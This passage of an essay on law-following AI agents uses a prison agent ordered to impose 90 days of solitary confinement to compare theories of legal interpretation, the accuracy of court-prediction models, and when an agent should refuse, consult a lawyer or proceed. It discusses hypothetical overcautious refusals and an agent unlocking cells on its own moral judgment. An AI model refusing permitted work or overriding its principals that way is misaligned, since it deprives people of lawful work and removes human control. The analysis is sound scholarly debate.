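An agent could rely on its own reading of the constitution, statutes and precedents. That would let it deal with rules that courts never consider. But O'Keefe and colleagues worry that it might reach radically unorthodox conclusions and, if ready to act on them, could threaten the stability of the legal order. For example, an agent in charge of a prison might conclude that every long sentence is cruel. An agent might also find that the law is indeterminate, in which case further legal reasoning would not help. Outsiders would also need some way to tell an honest interpretation from an excuse.

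Alternatively, the agent could predict how a court would decide. They find this more appealing at first sight because it ties the agent to a human institution whose interpretations most American lawyers accept. But some rules never reach a court. The agent also may not factor bribery into its prediction, just as a federal judge may not when making an Erie guess about how a state's highest court would rule. Nor may it factor in its own ability to intimidate jurors, commit perjury or talk the president into a pardon.

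Such a prediction still requires some reasoning about cruelty, but it is safer than an independent moral judgment, mainly because it stays close to what judges have accepted. For the same reason, an AI system that relies on it will be slower to recognise a new kind of violation.

Later work leaves the choice open. In August 2025, more than forty scholars met at a workshop in Cambridge. According to its proceedings, predicting judgments is a crucial task for a law-following agent but "not the whole picture", because legal decisions also need explanations. Participants also raised the question of whether an agent should follow the words of a law (textualism) or its purpose (purposivism).

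In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) say the decisions designers have to make include the method of interpretation and the level of assurance that the agent will comply. They suggest giving AI systems the tools lawyers use on ambiguous texts, such as reasoning from precedent and standard rules for reading statutes. They also discuss Dworkin's approach of interpreting law in light of justice and fairness, but think AI systems cannot yet do this well. They deliberately do not take sides among Hart, Dworkin and Raz.

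That neutrality is reasonable for a research agenda, but a working agent has to choose a method of interpretation, and that choice decides much of the case. An agent that read "cruel" as people did in 1791 would probably have accepted the strap, while one that asked what the clause is meant to prevent might well have refused to use it.

The companies' published rules for their own models give limited help, at least in the versions that Kolt and colleagues discuss. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec requires its models to comply with applicable laws and ranks conflicting instructions in a "chain of command". That requirement does not settle what a model should do when people disagree about whether the law forbids an act. Anthropic's 2023 constitution for its Claude models drew partly on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights but offered little guidance on what to do when its values conflict. Anthropic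 replaced it with a much longer text in January 2026.

### An order for ninety days alone

Suppose a state prison uses an AI agent to assign prisoners to cells. A warden tells it to put a man in solitary confinement for 90 days, alone for about 23 hours a day, because guards found a mobile phone in his bunk. The prison's rules allow this penalty, and the man has no known mental illness.

American law has no general answer. In *Hutto v. Finney* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a 30-day limit on punitive isolation in the Arkansas prisons. But it weighed the length along with the crowding, filth and poor food in the cells, and it did not forbid longer isolation in all prisons. In *Davis v. Ayala* (2015), Justice Kennedy wrote separately that judges might one day have to decide whether prisons must adopt alternatives to long-term isolation. The Court did not take up the question over the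 next decade.

Some lower courts have condemned isolating prisoners with serious mental illness, and in *Porter v. Clarke* (2019) the Fourth Circuit condemned years of isolation on Virginia's death row. The United Nations' Nelson Mandela Rules forbid more than 15 consecutive days of solitary confinement, but they do not bind American courts. In this example, no court with authority over the prison has decided whether 90 days is too long for a healthy man.

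Suppose the agent arrives at these estimates, which are invented:

- a 70 per cent chance that 90 days alone is a cruel punishment for having a phone
- a 35 per cent chance that a court with authority over the prison would condemn it if someone brought the case
- a 15 per cent chance that existing sources already forbid it in terms that people can apply without moral argument

An agent might refuse any order whose chance of being illegal reaches a fixed threshold. Whether it refuses a given order then depends on which of the three figures its designers treat as the chance of illegality. The figure is 70 per cent for an inclusive positivist who thinks American officials treat cruelty as a test of lawful punishment, 35 per cent for someone who follows Holmes and equates law with a prediction, and 15 per cent for an exclusive positivist.

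| Threshold for refusing | Inclusive reading (70%) | Predictive reading (35%) | Exclusive reading (15%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| 25% | Refuse | Refuse | Proceed |
| 50% | Refuse | Proceed | Proceed |
| 80% | Proceed | Proceed | Proceed |

The three readings lead to the same action only if the threshold is at most 15 per cent or above 70 per cent. Very cautious and very compliant agents therefore do not need to decide which reading is correct, but an agent with a moderate threshold does.

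On the exclusive reading, most of the other 85 per cent is the chance that the law is unsettled, not the chance that the confinement is lawful. If designers tell the agent only to refuse violations, it has no instruction for unsettled law, and in practice it will carry out the order.

The predictive figure depends on what the agent predicts. A court might have a 35 per cent chance of condemning the confinement if it reached the question. But if only one prisoner in ten gets a ruling on that question, the chance that a court will ever condemn this man's confinement is 3.5 per cent, and the agent would proceed at every threshold in the table. A figure that low is realistic for damages claims, since *Pearson* allows courts to dismiss them without deciding whether the Constitution was violated. Designers who want a predictive agent should have it predict what a court would decide if it reached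 the question, without factoring in how likely the prisoner is to get a hearing.

A new ruling would change the three figures by different amounts. If a federal appeals court in another region ruled against 90 days of solitary confinement, the predictive figure might rise to 60 per cent. The exclusive figure would hardly change, because the decision would not bind this prison. The chance that the practice is cruel would rise only as far as the agent had reason to trust those judges on moral questions.

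If the Supreme Court upheld such confinement, the predictive and exclusive figures would fall almost to zero. The chance that it is cruel might still be 70 per cent, but an inclusive positivist who accepts standing final rulings as law would no longer treat 70 per cent as the chance that it is unlawful.

### How well models predict courts

A predictive agent can only be as reliable as its forecasts. In 2017 Daniel Katz, Michael Bommarito and Josh Blackman published a statistical model that they had tested on Supreme Court decisions from 1816 to 2015. According to *The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz, 2026), the model correctly predicted 70 per cent of case outcomes and 72 per cent of the justices' votes.

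Stiglitz built a newer model by further training Llama 3.1, an openly available language model, on material from the Court's 2010 to 2023 terms, including briefs, lower court decisions and transcripts of oral argument. He tested it on 56 cases from the term that began in October 2024. For comparison, he reran the 2017 method on the same term, using only information available by the time of oral argument.

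| Predictor, 2024 term | Case outcomes right | Votes right |
|---|---|---|
| Stiglitz's model | 82% | 74% |
| Human forecasters on a prediction website | 76% | 81% |
| The 2017 method, rerun | 73% | 68% |
| Always guessing that the Court will reverse | 73% | 65% |

The last row is there because the Court mostly takes cases that it suspects the lower court got wrong, so guessing "reverse" every time predicts case outcomes as well as the 2017 method did. Stiglitz's model was right in 46 cases, against 41 for that rule. The five-case difference could well be due to luck, and Stiglitz warns that the sample is small. He also cites a 2026 study by Amit Haim and colleagues, who prompted general-purpose language models to predict cases from the 2023 term. Their models got between 76 and 82 per cent right, slightly worse than human forecasters in that term.

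These averages are weak evidence of whether a court would condemn holding a prisoner alone for 90 days. The models predict whether the Supreme Court will reverse the lower court, not whether it will find a punishment cruel. If the lower court had condemned the punishment, a reversal would mean that the prison won. The prison's agent also has to decide before anyone has sued, whereas Stiglitz's model makes its prediction after the briefs and the oral argument, and it was noticeably less accurate when he left the argument out.

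The model did worst on criminal procedure, the category that includes most disputes about cruel punishment, where it predicted six of ten cases correctly. It identified only one of the six cases in which the justices unanimously upheld the lower court. Stiglitz thinks that when the model finds little evidence either way, it predicts the most common outcome.

That habit is a particular problem with first rulings, which by definition depart from the usual outcome. Suppose prisoners bring 100 challenges to practices that no court has condemned, and two succeed. A program that always predicts a win for the prison would be right 98 times and miss both first rulings. A model trained on American decisions up to 1965 would likewise have learned that courts tolerated whipping, and the main sign of change would have been Henley's insistence on safeguards.

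An agent that uses a threshold especially needs well-calibrated probabilities. If it gives each of a group of punishments a 35 per cent chance of condemnation, courts should end up condemning about 35 per cent of them. Stiglitz found that his model's probabilities for votes differed from the actual frequencies by about six percentage points on average. That is a good result, but it covers every kind of case the Court hears, and there are too few first rulings on moral clauses to check those separately.

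Testing a model on historical first rulings instead may not show whether it can predict them, because a current language model's training data may already include them. If a model is asked to predict, as if it were 1966, whether a court will condemn the strap, a correct answer might come only from Blackmun's opinion and the decades of decisions that cite it. Removing the names wouldn't solve this, because a model trained on later writing is also influenced by later attitudes to whipping.

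Stiglitz reduced this risk by training only on terms before the one he tested. He did not split cases from the same term between training and testing, because they share influences such as the public mood and relations among the justices. Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024, before the Court heard any of the test cases. A fair test on the strap would need a model whose training data stopped before December 1968.

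Researchers have looked for a related problem in tests where models identify what a cited case decided. In *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), replacing all the case names and citations with fictitious ones lowered accuracy by only 0.5 to 5.7 percentage points on 406 test items, so the models mostly worked from the passage in front of them. But GPT-6 Luna Decisions still chose the right answer 41.7 per cent of the time when given only the citation, about twice the 20 per cent expected from guessing among five options. This suggests that its training had covered many of the cases. *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026) hypothesises that memorised test material explains part of recent models' strong results in law, and introduces new tax problems to reduce the effect. Neither paper tests forecasts of rulings, where remembering the outcome would distort the results most.

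### Does the theory of law decide the design?

Designers do not have to choose a theory of law before they build the agent, although the table of thresholds suggests that they do. Even an exclusive positivist can want a cautious agent for reasons unrelated to legality. Suppose that wrongly imposing the 90 days would be nine times as bad as wrongly refusing to impose them. If *p* is the chance that the confinement is cruel, the expected harm is 9*p* if the agent proceeds and 1 − *p* if it refuses, so refusing is better whenever *p* is above 10 per cent. An exclusive positivist who sets *p* at 70 per cent can conclude that the agent should refuse while still maintaining that the law is unsettled.

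She could also ask the legislature for a new rule, such as one barring agents from isolating a prisoner for more than 15 days without a named official's written approval. The agent could apply that rule without moral reasoning, and breaking it would be unlawful under every theory that recognises the statute.

An inclusive positivist may believe that the 90 days are already unlawful and still not want software to act on its own view of cruelty. The estimate of 70 per cent is only as good as the agent's moral judgment, and thousands of copies of one agent might all make the same mistake, whereas human officials make different ones. She might therefore tell the agent to follow its forecast of how the courts will rule, or to leave hard cases to a person. She could justify this with Waluchow's distinction between whether a law is valid and whether an official must apply it.

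The theory of law matters most if the agent may refuse an order only when it is illegal. O'Keefe and colleagues describe an agent that is loyal to its principal within the bounds of the law. If the 90 days are in fact cruel but no source has settled the question, an exclusive positivist would say that this agent must carry out the order, and an inclusive positivist would say that it must refuse. The theory matters much less if the agent may also refuse or delay when an action could do serious and irreversible harm.

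Designers may also be unsure which theory is right, or what counts as cruel. Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, calls this normative uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what one ought to do and can remain even when one knows all the facts. A conscientious judge might know the measurements of a man's cell and what isolation does to his mind, and still not know whether she ought to forbid the isolation. She might also be unsure whether moral considerations should affect her decision as a judge.

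Designers usually fix a machine's objectives in advance. Cox argues that simply picking a theory for this purpose violates a principle called dominance and ignores the stakes. Under dominance, you should choose one option over another if it is at least as good on every view you take seriously and better on at least one.

If taking away the man's telephone privileges would discourage hidden phones just as well as 90 days in solitary confinement, an agent built only on the exclusive reading might find that no source forbids either penalty and choose between them at random. On the inclusive reading the milder penalty is clearly better, so the agent should choose it even without knowing which theory is true. Designers who are 60 per cent sure of one theory and build only that theory into the agent ignore the 40 per cent chance that they are mistaken, however serious the resulting wrong might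 be.

Alternatively, the designers could average across the theories. If they give the inclusive reading a weight of 40 per cent and the other two 30 per cent each, the chance of illegality is 0.4 × 70 + 0.3 × 35 + 0.3 × 15, or 43 per cent. The agent would refuse if its threshold were 25 per cent and proceed if it were 50. This takes every theory into account, but somebody still has to choose the weights and the threshold, so some of the hardwiring remains.

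Averaging also makes it harder for the agent to explain its decisions. A prisoner can hardly dispute a score of 43 per cent the way he could dispute a claim that 90 days in solitary confinement isn't cruel. Human judges don't necessarily explain themselves better. Cox argues that when judges respond rationally to normative uncertainty, the explanation they publish generally won't match their reasons for the decision.

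### Refusing, asking and proceeding

If the agent refuses, the man stays in his ordinary cell, and the warden can still move him without the agent. Refusing does little harm when the offence is a hidden phone. If the man had stabbed someone, refusing could leave other prisoners in danger until a human stepped in. The proceedings describe a similar problem in war, where an overcautious autonomous weapon might refuse to engage a lawful target and endanger the soldiers relying on it. AI companies already try to avoid both needless refusals and harmful compliance.

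Asking a human is usually better than refusing outright or obeying, provided there is time and the agent asks the right person. Kolt and colleagues point out that the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, sometimes requires an agent to seek clarification from its principal. In the prison, though, the principal is the warden, who has already said what he wants. The agent should instead put the legal question to someone outside the warden's chain of command, such as a lawyer in the state attorney general's office. According to the proceedings, consulting a human lawyer on every legal question would make agents far less efficient, so it makes sense to do this only for orders that could cause serious harm and on which the three estimates lead to different answers.

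Solitary confinement allows a compromise that whipping did not, because three days alone are much less likely to be cruel than 90 and a prison can end isolation at any time. The agent could assign the man to a solitary cell for three days, refer the rest of the order to the lawyer, and return him to his ordinary cell if nobody replies. This would also work in the stabbing case, where immediate separation matters most.

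The agent should proceed without asking when the risk is low on all three estimates or when a mistake would be easy to correct, as with a week's loss of telephone privileges. It should still record the order and its reasons so that the prisoner can challenge the decision. An agent can choose sensibly among these responses only if it notices the legal question. Kolt and colleagues recommend testing whether agents ask if their planned actions are legal, and they observe that existing evaluations mostly measure how well AI systems perform legal tasks.

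An agent that always waited for a ruling would have whipped Arkansas prisoners with the strap until a court ruled against the practice in December 1968. It would never have grown tired or disgusted, so it might have whipped more men than the guards did. After *Pearson*, such a ruling might never come, because courts can grant qualified immunity without deciding whether the conduct was unconstitutional.

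An agent that acted on its own moral reading might misjudge what is cruel, and it would repeat the error in every prison that used it. The danger is much smaller if the agent may only decline or delay. When it declines to put a man in solitary, people can still decide what happens to him. But if it unlocked the cells of men already in solitary because it judged their confinement cruel, it would be making the decision for everyone in the prison. The case for letting an agent act on a moral doubt is therefore strongest when it has been told to inflict something severe, nobody is in immediate danger, and a human can override it.

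When one company's agent runs hundreds of prisons, even its refusals could largely end a punishment that no court or legislature has rejected. By making the punishment rarer, they might also strengthen the argument that it is unusual. And they could keep the question out of court, because a prisoner who is never put in solitary has nothing to sue about. Stiglitz similarly worries that if people rely on forecasts to settle cases they expect to lose, judges may never see the disputes that would have changed the law.

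The first ruling would also have far greater effects if agents everywhere followed it. In their 2025 article, O'Keefe and his co-authors imagine one trial judge's interpretation changing the behaviour of every law-following agent, so that the judge's mistakes spread as quickly as his insights. They suggest sending disputes about the law governing such agents to panels of trial judges chosen at random from around the country.

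A panel would still need a real dispute, because American federal courts do not give advisory opinions. An agent's refusal could help create that dispute. If the warden overrode the refusal and ordered the 90 days himself, the prisoner could ask for an injunction before serving most of the punishment. The judges could not then use qualified immunity to avoid deciding whether the confinement was cruel.
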